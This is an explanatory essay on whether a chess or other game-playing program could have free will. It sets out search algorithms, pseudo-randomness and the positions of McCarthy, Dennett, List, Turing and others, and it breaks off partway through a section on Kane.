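# Could a game-playing computer program have free will?

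## What does free will mean here, and how does a program choose a move?

A chess program takes in a position and returns a move. It typically tries out many legal moves in memory, scores the positions they lead to and picks the move with the best score. Chess players and engineers call this choosing, which raises two questions that philosophers have long asked about people. Could the program have chosen a different move? And was the choice its own, or that of the people who wrote its code and gave it the goal of winning?

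The same questions come up for programs that play Go or checkers, and lately for language models that play open-ended games. Answering either question requires a definition of free will, and a false picture of how the program works quickly leads to wrong answers.

### Free will and determinism

Free will is the capacity to choose among courses of action with the control needed for the choice to be one's own. Most philosophers could accept this definition because it leaves open what that control consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) likewise uses the term for a significant kind of control over one's actions, and it describes the long dispute over which kind.

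Some definitions of free will are too demanding to be of much use here. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), the philosopher Christian List warns against requiring that a free choice override the laws of nature, or that a free agent control everything that ever shaped its character. No human being meets those requirements, so a chess program's failure to meet them would tell us nothing specific to chess or computers. Other philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, define free will as whatever control moral responsibility requires. That definition is reasonable for people but awkward for game programs. Hardly anyone thinks that an engine deserves punishment for a losing move, but it seems hasty to conclude from this alone that the engine did not choose the move.

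Determinism is the thesis that a system's complete state at one time, together with its laws or rules, fixes every later state. Philosophers usually apply it to the whole world and the laws of nature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* does. The idea is more modest for a program, which McCarthy (2000), a computer scientist writing on free will in robots, calls deterministic if its specification is complete and contains no random element.

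Unlike a deterministic world, which has nothing outside it, a deterministic chess program has an opponent. The program's move follows from its code, its stored data and its inputs, which include the opponent's last move. Even if the opponent had the strongest kind of free will anyone has described, the program would still be deterministic, because the same code with the same data and inputs would produce the same reply.

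Determinism is also different from fate, though people confuse the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fated event as one that happens no matter what anyone does. A chess program's move isn't fated in this sense because it depends on the program's calculation, and a different score at one point in that calculation can produce a different move.

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilism is the view that it can't. Some incompatibilists, called libertarians (the name has nothing to do with politics here), hold that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false. Others hold that people don't have free will.

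Compatibilism is the majority view among academic philosophers. In the latest PhilPapers Survey, run in late 2020, 59.2% of the 1,758 respondents to the free will question accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8% towards libertarianism and 11.2% towards there being no free will (PhilPeople, *Free will* results page). In a narrower group of departments, chosen to match an earlier survey, support for compatibilism rose from 59.1% in 2009 to 62.8% in 2020. Fewer than a quarter of the invited philosophers finished the survey, so the percentages are imprecise, but the order of the three views is clear enough.

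The survey question did not mention machines, so the 59% figure does not show how many respondents think a chess program could have free will. Compatibilism only rules out determinism as an obstacle. A deterministic program could still lack whatever else a compatibilist requires, as a thermostat presumably does. If incompatibilism is true, a deterministic program has no free will, however well it plays.

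### Alternatives and sourcehood

*Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will* (Timpe, 2018) distinguishes two accounts of the control involved in free will that philosophers often conflate. Suppose that someone drives to work. On the first account, she drove freely only if she could also have cycled or skipped work altogether. This account requires alternative possibilities, which are different actions that an agent is able to perform in a given situation. The second account mainly concerns where the choice came from. It requires sourcehood, which means that the action must originate in the agent in the way that makes it the agent's own.

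Many philosophers think free will requires both having alternatives and being the source of what one does, and everyday speech covers both with the phrase "up to me". A game program can meet one demand without meeting the other. In a chess position with exactly one legal move, a program has no alternative within the rules, though its own code still produces the reply. If a program instead picks among its legal moves by throwing a die, several moves could come up, but that alone does not make the program the source of the result in any interesting sense. Timpe makes the general point that knowing what could have happened instead does not tell us why the actual outcome happened.

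Compatibilists and incompatibilists can each accept either conception of free will. Both can insist on alternatives but disagree about what "able" means, and that disagreement is most of the dispute over whether a deterministic program could have played a different move. They can also both insist on sourcehood but disagree about what it requires. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that prior causes determine every human choice, but he still held that an action is up to you when it comes about through you. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant that your own choice, based on how you see the options, produces the action, and external circumstances do not compel it. Source incompatibilists think this requires too little. Michael McKenna, whom Timpe quotes, summarizes their objection without endorsing it. They object that if determinism is true, the sources of an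 action do not originate in the agent, because one can trace them to factors outside her.

A chess program's move can be traced back in two steps, first to the code and then to a programmer. A human's choice traces back through upbringing and genes, and nobody has a full record of that chain. When philosophers disagree about whose choice a program's move is, much of their disagreement is about whether the shorter chain makes a difference in principle.

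### From position to move

When engineers say that a program chooses a move, they mean that it runs a procedure. In McCarthy's basic version, the program lists the available moves, scores each one and takes the move with the highest score.

The program starts with a description of the position, including where the pieces are. The computer scientist Tsan-sheng Hsu (2025) explains in his course slides, *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, that the description must also include whose turn it is and some of the game's history, because a player who has already moved the king may no longer castle. The program uses this description to generate every legal move.

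Next, the program looks ahead. For each move, it generates the opponent's possible replies, then its own possible answers to those, and so on. These branching sequences of moves and replies form a game tree, which grows very fast. With 20 legal moves at every turn, looking three half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) leads to 8,000 final positions, five leads to 3.2 million, and seven to 1.28 billion. No computer can follow every branch of a chess game to the end, so the program has to stop somewhere and estimate.

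The estimate comes from an evaluation function, a rule or trained network that gives a position a number for how good it is for the player. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed one that is mostly a weighted count of material:

f(P) = 200(K − K′) + 9(Q − Q′) + 5(R − R′) + 3(B − B′ + N − N′) + (P − P′) + …

The letters stand for the number of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns (inside the brackets, P counts pawns), and the primed letters stand for the opponent's. A queen is worth nine pawns. The king is worth 200, more than everything else on the board combined, so that no gain of material can make up for losing it. Smaller terms account for weak pawns and the number of moves available to each side.

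Finally, the program must use the scores at the ends of the branches to choose a move at the root, which requires an assumption about the opponent. Shannon made the usual one, that the opponent will pick whatever is worst for the program. The program therefore scores each of its moves by the lowest-scoring reply and plays the move whose lowest score is highest. This rule is called minimax.

A small case shows the whole thing. The program has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each.

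| Program's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −2 | −2 |
| B | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Move A could lead to the best result on the board, +3, but it is worth −2 against the opponent's best reply. Move B is worth 0 at worst, so the program plays B.

The choice of B depends on the minimax rule. A program that assumed the most favorable reply would play A for the possible +3. One that averaged the replies would score both moves at +0.5 and need another way to decide. The legal moves and scores therefore do not determine the choice without a rule, but with minimax the calculation can end only in B. Yet A was a legal move, and the program worked out what would follow from it. Compatibilists and incompatibilists judge this situation differently.

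Real programs repeat the same step at every level of a much deeper tree, taking the lowest score where the opponent is to move and the highest where the program is. They also skip many positions. Suppose the program has already calculated that B is worth 0. It then turns to A and evaluates the reply worth −2 first. A can now be worth no more than −2, so the program rejects it without computing the +3. This shortcut, called alpha-beta search, never changes the value that minimax would give the position, but it lets a program reject a move after examining only part of what could follow.

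Shannon also saw that a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces can be badly wrong. If the search stops just after the program's queen has taken a pawn, the material count shows a pawn gained, even if the opponent will capture the queen on the next turn. The remedy is to keep searching such lines until the captures have stopped, and only then score the position.

### Three kinds of player

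Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, worked broadly in this way, examining about 200 million positions a second. In *Deep Blue* (2001), its builders Campbell, Hoane and Hsu attribute its success to several factors, including a chess search engine on a single chip, a massively parallel design, a strong emphasis on searching some lines more deeply than others, and a complex evaluation function. People decided which features of a position that function would count. When Deep Blue preferred one position to another, an engineer could in principle point to the terms in the sum that made the difference.

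AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind presented in 2017, has no such list of terms. Its evaluation function is a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. Given a position, the network estimates the final result and gives each legal move a probability, which is a first guess about which moves are worth exploring. A search then explores the tree, mostly following moves that have a high probability or have turned out well so far, and averages the estimated results. Because the search keeps returning to the opponent's strongest replies, the averages move towards the cautious values that minimax would give.

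The network acquires its numbers by self-play, training in which a program improves by playing games against itself. At the start the numbers are random and the play is terrible. After each batch of games the training procedure adjusts the network in two ways: its estimates move closer to the results that the games actually had, and its first guesses move closer to the moves that the search ended up preferring. The improved network makes for a better search, which supplies better material for the next round. DeepMind's engineers gave AlphaZero the rules of chess, the training procedure and a definition of winning. They did not tell it what a queen is worth. (The idea of a program that improves its own scoring is much older: Arthur Samuel's checkers program did so in the 1950s.)

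A language-model agent is a large language model connected to memory, tools and a control loop so that it can plan and act over many steps. The model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next fragment. The software picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To play a game, the control loop describes the current situation in words, the model generates text that ends in an action, and the loop carries out the action and reports the result. This doesn't require a game tree or an evaluation function. The generated text may include a comparison of several options before the action, but the model doesn't have to consider every legal move, and it can produce an illegal one, which the loop then has to catch. People usually set the goal in plain language, and in an open-ended game the instruction may be as loose as "explore".

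"The program chose B" can describe quite different events. Deep Blue explicitly compares moves by standards that people wrote down. AlphaZero also compares moves, but by standards it learned in training. A language-model agent may compare moves only in the text it generates, and it is unclear how far that text reflects the computation that produced the move.

### Seeds, and machines that do not repeat themselves

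Many game programs use random numbers, for instance to vary their openings or to settle ties. Language-model agents commonly use them to pick each fragment of text. Such programs are usually still deterministic, because the numbers are pseudo-random, meaning that a fixed formula produces them from a starting number called the seed.

A toy generator multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from the seed 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5. Suppose the program from the earlier example has a third move, C, which is also worth 0, and it breaks the tie by playing B when the next number is below 8 and C otherwise. Over six such ties it plays B, B, C, C, C, B. Restarting the program with the seed 7 and the same positions always produces the same six moves, though an observer who didn't know the formula might see a player with changeable tastes. With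 the seed 2, the sequence begins C, B, B, B, and it is also the same every time.

The mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing described the same possibility in 1948. His example, which Proudfoot discusses in a chapter on Turing's view of free will, is a machine that uses the digits of π where another machine would throw dice. It looks partly random from the outside but is fully determined. Programmers routinely rely on this determinism when a program crashes in the middle of a game, rerunning it with the recorded seed and inputs to reproduce the crash.

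Some machines use a physical source of chance, such as electronic noise or radioactive decay. They have no seed to set, so a run can be repeated only if the random numbers were recorded. In 1949, Shannon used relays to build a chess machine that handled up to six pieces. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, it had a built-in random element, so it did not always make the same move in the same position.

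In practice, even programs without any such device do not always choose the same move in the same position. Tournament programs play against a clock. If the computer is briefly busy with something else, the search gets less far before time runs out, and a shallower search may lead to a different move. Timing also matters in programs that run on many processors at once. The processors share a table of results, and whichever happens to write to it first affects what the others find there.

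Rounding errors can also affect which move a neural network chooses. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, if a computer keeps three digits, adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Chips that run large networks split long sums among many units, and the order of addition can vary with the software or with how many other requests the machine is handling. The differences are tiny, but they can change the choice when two moves or two words have almost equal scores, and the rest of the game may then be different.

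None of these cases shows that determinism has failed. In each, the second run started from a slightly different state or received slightly different inputs, because another process was running or a signal arrived a little later. The programmer had repeated the code, the seed and the position, but not the complete state of the machine. Whether that complete state determines what the machine does next is a question about physics, and the answer is the same for the computer as for its human opponent.

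## Could a deterministic program have made a different move?

The simplest argument for yes is that A was legal in the two-move example, so it was one of the program's options. *Chess, Artificial Intelligence and Free Will?* (2005), a post on a chess club's blog, reprints a passage in which the AI professor David McAllester defends roughly this position. An undecided person with two options seems to him to be in the same situation as a chess computer that hasn't finished calculating. The laws of the computer's operation already determine its move, but "it could play A" need only mean that A is a legal option.

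The rules determine whether a move is legal, however, not whether a player can make it. If a programmer forgot to include en passant, an unusual pawn capture, in a program's move generator, the program could never make that capture, even when it was legal. A language-model agent, by contrast, can produce illegal moves. The online essay *Possibility and Could-ness* states the remaining objection bluntly: a machine can't make choices, because it couldn't have done anything else.

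### The consequence argument

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave this objection its standard form, the consequence argument. The name comes from the idea that if determinism is true, everything we do is a consequence of the laws of nature and the remote past. Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist who rejects the argument, restates it in his book *Freedom Evolves* (2003). Vallicella, in *Dennett on the Consequence Argument Against Compatibilism*, sets out Dennett's version, which runs roughly as follows:

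1. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and events in the distant past completely fix whether I go or stay.
2. Neither the laws of nature nor those past events are up to me.
3. So circumstances that are not up to me completely fix whether I go or stay.
4. If an action of mine is not up to me, it is not free.
5. So if determinism is true, I do not freely go or freely stay.

Getting from step 3 to step 5 requires a further principle, that whatever is completely fixed by things that are not up to me is itself not up to me. Van Inwagen makes a principle of this kind explicit, and much of the later debate is about whether to accept it.

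The argument is easy to adapt to a chess program:

1. The program's code, stored data and inputs completely fix which move it plays.
2. It is not up to the program what its code, stored data and inputs are.
3. So circumstances that are not up to the program completely fix which move it plays.
4. If the program's move is not up to the program, the program does not play it freely.

The argument about programs needs weaker assumptions than the one about humans. It requires determinism only in the program's calculation, so it would still apply if there were real chance elsewhere in the physical world.

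Someone might object to step 2 on the grounds that AlphaZero helped produce some of what now fixes its move. Its stored numbers came from games it played against itself, and its opponent's last move is partly a reply to its own earlier moves. But earlier code, numbers and inputs fixed those moves too, and the chain leads back to a training procedure and random starting numbers that were not up to AlphaZero. Incompatibilists make the same point about people who say they formed their own characters.

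### One changed score

Compatibilists often answer that the program would have moved differently if something had been different. In the original example, B was worth 0 and A was worth −2, because one of the opponent's two replies to A scored −2. If the program had scored that reply at +2 and everything else had stayed the same, the replies to A would have scored +3 and +2. Minimax would have given A the lower score, +2, and the program would have played A. Any score above 0 would have had the same effect.

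This counterfactual confirms that the move wasn't fated, and it shows which part of the machine's state mattered. The computer's complete state was enough to produce B, but much of that state had nothing to do with chess. For example, changing the holiday photographs stored on the computer would not have affected the move.

This conditional doesn't show that the program could have played A when the score was −2. A thermostat would have switched the heating on if the room had been colder, but nobody concludes that it could have done so in the warm room. An incompatibilist can accept everything in the previous two paragraphs and add that the program's code and inputs also fixed the score of −2. Compatibilists who want to say that the program could have played A therefore need an account of "could" that goes beyond the conditional.

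### What the program's place in the world allows

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, had a practical reason for wanting an account of "can" that is compatible with determinism. A program that chooses what to do by comparing the results of the actions it can take needs some sense of "can". It has to be able to show that it has alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine". McCarthy repeated the point in a letter headed *Free will and determinism* (1984), writing that a robot clearly needs to apply the word "can" to itself.

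Their definition treats the world as a system of connected parts. Each part has a state, and its next state follows from its present state and the signals it receives. To find out what a part p can do, one disconnects the lines that carry its signals to the other parts and treats the loose ends as inputs that anyone could set. They then write

can(p, π, s)

where s is the starting situation and π is some condition, such as the box being under the bananas. The formula is true if there is some sequence of signals on the loose ends that would eventually bring about π. The definition deliberately ignores whatever determines the signals that p will in fact send.

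They give a small example with three parts, each of which stores a number that starts at 0. At every step, part 2 adds to its number the signal from part 1 and twice the signal from part 3. Part 1 sends 2 at the first step and 1 at every later step, while part 3 always sends 0. Part 2's number therefore goes 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and is never 1.

Part 1 could have made part 2's number 1, because if we cut part 1's line and send a 1 at the first step instead of the 2, the number becomes 1. Part 3 couldn't have done it. Whatever part 3 sends, the 2 from part 1 still arrives, so the number rises to at least 2 and never comes down again. In his 2000 paper on free will in robots, McCarthy says that part 1 can put part 2 in state 1 "but won't".

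On this definition, a chess program can also play A, even though it won't. If someone cut the line between the program and the board and sent A, the position after A would appear. Changing A's score from −2 to +2 would affect only what the program does, because A is available at either score.

The opponent's moves come from outside the program, and McCarthy and Hayes offer two ways to account for them. The first requires one fixed sequence of signals that achieves the goal whatever comes in from outside, so a program can win only if it could write down all its moves in advance. The second lets the signals depend on what comes in, so a program can win if some player in its place would win against any defense. But suppose there is a forced win in thirty moves that the program searches too shallowly to find. A perfect player in its place would win, so by the second test the program can win too.

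McCarthy and Hayes admit it is counterintuitive that what a thing can do depends on its position and not on the thing itself. Their remedy is to make the cut between a person and the world further inside the person. If the cut is at the joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If it is at the nerves that drive the muscles, he can't do that, but he can still ride a unicycle he has never learned to ride. If it is at an imagined "organ of will", which passes decisions to the rest of the brain, he can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it.

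The program with the missing en passant code shows the same effect. With the cut at its output, it can capture en passant, because the right signal would produce that move. It can't if the cut comes just before the final selection, because it still has to generate its own list of moves. One can keep narrowing the meaning of "can" until a player can do only what it actually does. McCarthy and Hayes consider this narrowest sense superfluous and think each of the wider ones is useful for some purpose.

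The narrowest "can" is the one that interests incompatibilists. They can accept that the wider notions are useful and still object that McCarthy and Hayes's definition describes a system with a cut line. In the real system, the line was intact and carried the program's own output, which the code and inputs had fixed. The definition is also very permissive. Under it, a program that always plays the first legal move on its list can play every other legal move, and so can a program with a fault that makes it always play B. McCarthy and Hayes have shown that nothing outside the program prevented it from playing A. That is part of what people mean by being free to do something, but it leaves out what happens inside the program.

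### Computing the options and then choosing

McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, adds a condition on the inside. A system has this simple kind of free will if it first computes its possible actions and their consequences, and then decides which action is preferable and does it. He expresses the idea in two sentences of situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions:

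(1) Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s), s), s)

(2) Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2

Here s is the present situation, actor is whoever or whatever is acting, and a1 and a2 are the two actions available. Result(a1, s) is the situation a1 would lead to from s. Prefers takes an actor and two situations, and is true if the actor prefers the first situation. Choose gives the action the actor picks. Does(actor, a1, s) is the event of the actor doing a1 in s, and Occurs is true if an event happens in a situation. Sentence (1) means that the actor does what it chooses. Sentence (2) means that it chooses a1 if it prefers the result of a1 to that of a2, and otherwise chooses a2.

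McCarthy's own example is a man called greedy John, who always prefers to be richer. One action would leave John with two million dollars and the other with one million, so it follows that he takes the two million.

In the chess example, let a1 be A and a2 be B, and let the program prefer the resulting situation with the higher minimax value. A leads to −2 and B to 0, so Prefers is false, Choose gives B, and B occurs. With the changed score, A leads to +2, so Prefers becomes true and A occurs. The list of options is the same in both cases.

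The part of the theory that deals with Result is nondeterministic by itself, because it gives the consequences of A and of B without specifying which action will happen. Sentence (2) then determines the action. McCarthy thinks this explains how choice is compatible with determinism, because a deterministic process uses a nondeterministic theory of what might happen to work out what to do. The situations in that theory describe the world only partially, much as a chess program's search covers positions and scores but not the room where the game is played.

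Chess programs meet this standard because they compare the consequences of their moves. The usual tic-tac-toe program also compares moves, so it has simple free will. Most other programs don't make such comparisons, and McCarthy doubts that many animals do. He supposes that a frog flicks its tongue at a fly without comparing the consequences of catching it and leaving it alone, although he says a suitable experiment could change his mind.

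McCarthy also says that two programs can play identically although only one has this kind of free will. Tic-tac-toe has few enough positions that a programmer could store the right move for each in a table. A program that looked up its moves there would play exactly like one that calculated them, but it would have no simple free will because it would never consider an alternative. Ken Thompson built programs of this type for chess endings with five or fewer pieces. An engine that calculates in the middle of the game and uses such a table at the end would therefore lose its simple free will when it switched to the table, though it might then play better. AlphaZero's network would also lack simple free will if it played its first guess without searching.

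In his 2000 paper, McCarthy ascribes no free will to a car, "a minimal kind" to a chess program and a lot to a human being. A chess program typically compares only the scores of its moves, whereas a human player compares their consequences in detail. People also think about their set of options as a whole. A chess player may notice that a position is cramped, meaning that it offers few moves that aren't disastrous, and may try to put the opponent in such a position for that reason alone. McCarthy suggests that a program that could match Deep Blue with a millionth of the computation would probably need a richer choice structure like this, which he equates with more free will. He adds in 2005 that chess programs are not conscious of the free will they have.

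An incompatibilist will reply that an option listed inside the program may not be an option in the world, just as a road map may show two routes out of a town when a landslide has blocked one. The chess program's search needs a branch for A in order to reject A, but the scores and the rule for comparing them meant that it would reject A. On this view, McCarthy has explained why a deterministic agent has to treat several actions as possible until it has decided, but he hasn't shown that more than one of them was possible. McCarthy seems to care little whether this is called free will, since he lets readers call it "imitation free will" if their philosophy forbids them to call it real. His account does distinguish a program that weighs A against B from one that is jammed on B, which the 1969 definition of "can" did not. The consequence argument disputes that this difference amounts to an ability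 to do otherwise.

### Two chess programs in a deterministic world

Christopher Taylor and Dennett approach the question by considering how people find out what something can do. Their 2002 paper and Dennett's *Freedom Evolves* (2003) describe two chess programs that play each other repeatedly on one computer. The programs use pseudo-random numbers, so the games differ. But if someone switched the computer off and restarted it, they write, "exactly the same variegated series of games would spin out" (quoted in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*).

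Suppose one of the programs loses a game that castling would have saved. To find out whether it could have castled, we have to vary the situation slightly, perhaps by changing a random number or moving an irrelevant pawn. Restarting the computer and replaying the series doesn't help, because the program will fail to castle in that game every time, whether it has no code for castling or has castled in nine out of ten similar positions. If it castles in many of the variations, it is reasonable to say that it could have castled and was unlucky. If it never does, because finding the benefit of castling takes a deeper search than it can finish in time, then it couldn't have.

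In *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (2010), a revised version of the paper, Taylor and Dennett state the method in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. Saying that something could have happened means that it happens in at least one world in some set X, which the speaker has to choose sensibly. Taylor and Dennett discuss a footnote in which the philosopher J. L. Austin describes missing a very short putt and insists that he could have holed it with conditions exactly as they were. If Austin were a hopeless golfer, it would be cheating to include in X a world where years of lessons had made him a champion. But they see no good reason to limit X to worlds identical to ours up to the moment of the putt.

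Austin himself says that further experiments might confirm his belief that he could have holed the putt. A blog post that shares the paper's title, *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (2010), points out that any further putt takes place in slightly different conditions, so it can count as evidence only if such conditions are relevant to what Austin could have done.

Dennett used the same reasoning against Sam Harris, a writer who denies free will, in an exchange reprinted in Miessler's *Daniel Dennett is Wrong About Free Will*. For Harris, an agent is free only if it could have acted differently with the whole universe, including its brain, in precisely the same state. Dennett answers that nobody can assess an ability by "replaying the tape". A car doing 60 miles an hour may well be able to do 80, but it won't do so while the driver's foot stays exactly where it is.

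In the two-move example, this method's verdict depends on where the score of −2 came from. Suppose the program ran out of time halfway through an exchange of pieces, and searching one half-move deeper would have found a recapture and raised the score to +2. A few more milliseconds would then have led it to play A, so it could have played A in Taylor and Dennett's sense. Now suppose the reply wins two of the program's pawns however deeply the program searches. To get a score of +2, somebody would have to move the pieces or rewrite the evaluation function, and neither change leaves the same program in a similar situation, so it couldn't have played A. Taylor and Dennett's account therefore distinguishes the two cases, whereas the bare counterfactual, that the program would have played A if it had scored the reply at +2, is true in both.

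Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, gives an incompatibilist reply to Dennett's argument that determinism does not make everything inevitable, because some things in a deterministic world could still have gone differently. She distinguishes two senses of "could". In the broad sense, a program could have castled if it castles in some closely similar world; in the narrow sense, only if it castles in some world that was identical up to that moment. Under Dennett's own definition of determinism, exactly one future is possible in the narrow sense. This is consistent with his claim about the broad sense, but Steward concludes that he gets at best a heavily qualified version of what he wanted. She thinks Dennett is wrong to assume that a scientifically respectable account of human freedom has to be compatibilist, but she is not arguing against human freedom itself.

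A commenter on the blog post similarly complained that this is like saying the golfer could have made the shot if the grass had been at a different angle. The blogger answered that Taylor and Dennett are concerned with what determinism means for our moral and practical lives, not with the metaphysics. Dennett seems to agree. In *Natural Freedom*, a reply to critics of his book, he says he and Taylor chose to sidestep the basic argument for incompatibilism "instead of disposing of it". He also grants that some definable kinds of free will are incompatible with determinism, and asks whether they matter.

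Dennett is surely right that the way to test a chess engine is to run it on similar games, not to replay a single game from the same seed. Such tests measure a general ability, like a pianist's ability to play a sonata, which she has even while asleep. Incompatibilists want to know whether the program was able to exercise its general ability on this occasion, with the random number it actually drew. Similar games are good evidence of the general ability, but they can't settle that question, because some part of the state was different in each of them.

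### Alternatives at the level of agency

List accepts more of the incompatibilist's demand than Dennett does. He thinks free will requires more than one possible course of action, and he admits that a system running on deterministic algorithms never has more than one when described in full detail. But he thinks the fully detailed description is the wrong place to look for alternatives.

One can describe a computer as a vast number of binary operations in its circuits. One can also describe it more coarsely, as a player that has a goal and is comparing moves. List calls the detailed state a micro-state and the coarser one a macro-state. Many micro-states can correspond to a single macro-state, in the way that many arrangements of air molecules correspond to one temperature. A small diagram shows what follows:

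```
Micro-level                 Level of agency

m1 ---> plays A                     +---> plays A
                            M ------|
m2 ---> plays B                     +---> plays B

                            M = {m1, m2}
```

Here, m1 and m2 are two complete states of the machine, down to the last bit. Each has one arrow leading out of it, so only one move is possible from each, and the machine is deterministic at this micro-level. M is a coarser description that fits both states, such as "it is the program's turn, its goal is to win, and it is comparing A with B". M has two arrows because one of its states leads to A and the other to B, so both moves are possible given this macro-state alone. List concludes that a system can be deterministic at one level of description and indeterministic at another, and that an agent's alternatives are those that exist at the level where we explain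 its behavior as an agent's.

List's proposal differs from Taylor and Dennett's, although both look beyond the exact state of the machine. Taylor and Dennett work out what a program can do in one situation by asking what happens in similar ones. List says that M is the complete description of the situation at the level of agency, and that it really leaves two moves open.

The two-move example raises a difficulty for him, because the alternatives exist at the higher level only if the description leaves out the program's reason for its move. Let m1 be a state in which the program scores the critical reply at +2, and m2 a state in which it scores the reply at −2. If M leaves out the scores, it covers both states, and both moves are possible. But a good explanation of why the program played B would mention that it rated B above A. If M includes those ratings and the rule that the program always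 plays the highest-rated move, it no longer covers m1, and only B is possible.

List might respond as he does to the case of Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said that he could do no other. On List's reading, Luther did have a real choice, because strong reasons against an option don't remove it, and he was simply unwilling to abandon his values. List also accepts that a free agent can be predictable, because it may choose for intelligible reasons. This account is plausible for Luther, since no exact law links people's values to their actions, but it fits a minimax program less well, because the program follows its rule without exception.

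Incompatibilists can object more generally that M has two arrows only because it leaves information out. A die in mid-throw may be bound to land on four. The description "a die in the air" fits all six results, but this doesn't give the die any alternatives. McCarthy, though he is a compatibilist, describes higher-level openness in much the same terms. He imagines superhuman Martians who predict a program's move from its electronics. A person with less computing power could run the program on another machine and get the same answer. An ordinary chess player might only rule out the obvious blunders and be left with two possible moves. McCarthy calls the chess player's model a nondeterministic approximation, which suggests that the openness belongs to the model.

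List can partly answer this, because the two arrows leading out of M don't depend on anybody's ignorance. An engineer who knew that the machine was in m2 would still agree that M covers one state that leads to A and another that leads to B. List would add that describing many systems as agents is indispensable for explaining what they do, and that we normally take being indispensable to a good explanation as a sign that something is real. The die is not a counterexample to his full view, because nobody needs to treat a die as an agent to explain how it lands.

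But the engineer can also say that the machine is never in M without being in either m1 or m2. A move that is possible given M may not be possible given the machine's actual state, which is what produces the move. Anyone with a chess program's code, seed and inputs can check this by running m2 again and watching it lead to B. List's argument therefore gives a good reason to keep speaking of options when we explain a program's play, but it won't persuade anyone who already thinks that freedom requires more than one possible future from the machine's complete state.

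Someone who rejects all these accounts wants two arrows leading out of m2 itself. The blog post *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* raises a problem for this demand: what would make the difference between the two futures? It couldn't be the program's scores, goal or rule for comparing moves, since those would be the same whichever move it played.

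## Would randomness or unpredictability make a program free?

A physical source of chance would give the program two possible futures. Suppose that moves B and C are both worth 0 and that the program breaks the tie with a Geiger counter next to some radium. It plays B if the number of clicks in the next second is even and C if it is odd. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing in the earlier state of the world fixes the count, so the program really could play either move.

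Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, describes a digital computer with a random element, which has instructions to throw a die, or do something electronically equivalent, and store the result. He says people sometimes describe such a machine as having free will, "though I would not use this phrase myself". He doesn't explain why, but he adds that an observer can't normally distinguish it from a machine that uses the digits of π instead.

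Turing returned to the subject in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, according to the Turing archive's catalogue. He said that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but the behavior of a programmed computer is completely determined. He suggested that our feeling of free will may be an illusion, or that we may really have free will although nothing in our behavior reveals it. In the second case, even a perfect imitation by a machine would be a sham. Turing didn't know how to decide between these possibilities. In either case, he said, a machine that imitates a brain must appear to have free will, and a roulette wheel or a supply of radium could produce that appearance. But he thought neither was necessary, because a determined machine can look random to anyone who doesn't know how it is built.

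Turing once held a very different view. Proudfoot describes an early unpublished essay in which Turing wrote that our will can determine what atoms do in part of the brain, and that the rest of the body amplifies the effect. This resembles the view of the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who argued in 1928 that quantum physics removed the scientific objection to free will. A Geiger counter wouldn't give a program the kind of will the young Turing described, because no will controls the radium.

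### A tie that nothing in the program breaks

The standard objection to basing freedom on chance is the luck objection. If the tie happened twice from the same state, the count might be even the first time, so the program would play B, and odd the second time, so it would play C. Its code, scores, goal and rule for ties would be the same both times, so none of them would explain why it played B rather than C. The program would rule out A, which is worth only −2, but that would be determined, and it would have no control over whether it played B or C.

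Proudfoot makes the same point about alternatives and sourcehood. A machine with a roulette wheel could have acted differently only in the sense that the wheel could have stopped elsewhere, and it is the origin of its behavior only in the sense that the spin determined it. Eddington himself wrote that leaving the mind at the mercy of uncaused impulses seemed contrary to its dignity.

A proposal of Turing's for training machines, which Proudfoot quotes, illustrates the objection. He suggested giving each machine a tape of random 0s and 1s to use in its choices. An experimenter could secretly fake ten of the digits to steer one machine's development. About one in 1,024 of the other machines would get the same ten digits by chance and develop just as well. If the ten choices were not the first machine's own because the experimenter made them, it is hard to see why they would be the lucky machine's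 own when nobody made them.

Unequal odds don't remove the problem. A language-model agent might give one action a probability of 90% and another 10%, and those odds come from the model. But if the software used a physical random source to choose between them and picked the unlikely action, nothing about the model would explain why it picked that action this time instead of the likely one.

Some libertarians accept a version of the objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, they argue that an action can't be up to the agent if earlier events caused it, even nondeterministically, so free actions must be uncaused. On this view the program's move isn't free, because the signal from the counter causes it.

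### Kane's divided will

In *Libertarianism*, the philosopher Robert Kane (2009) argues that a choice can be undetermined without being a matter of luck. He holds that free will requires us to be the ultimate source of at least some of our purposes. Most of our free actions may follow from our existing character, and may even be determined. But we must have helped to form that character through some earlier undetermined choices, which Kane calls self-forming actions. Otherwise, the causes of our character would all trace back to things we had no part in.

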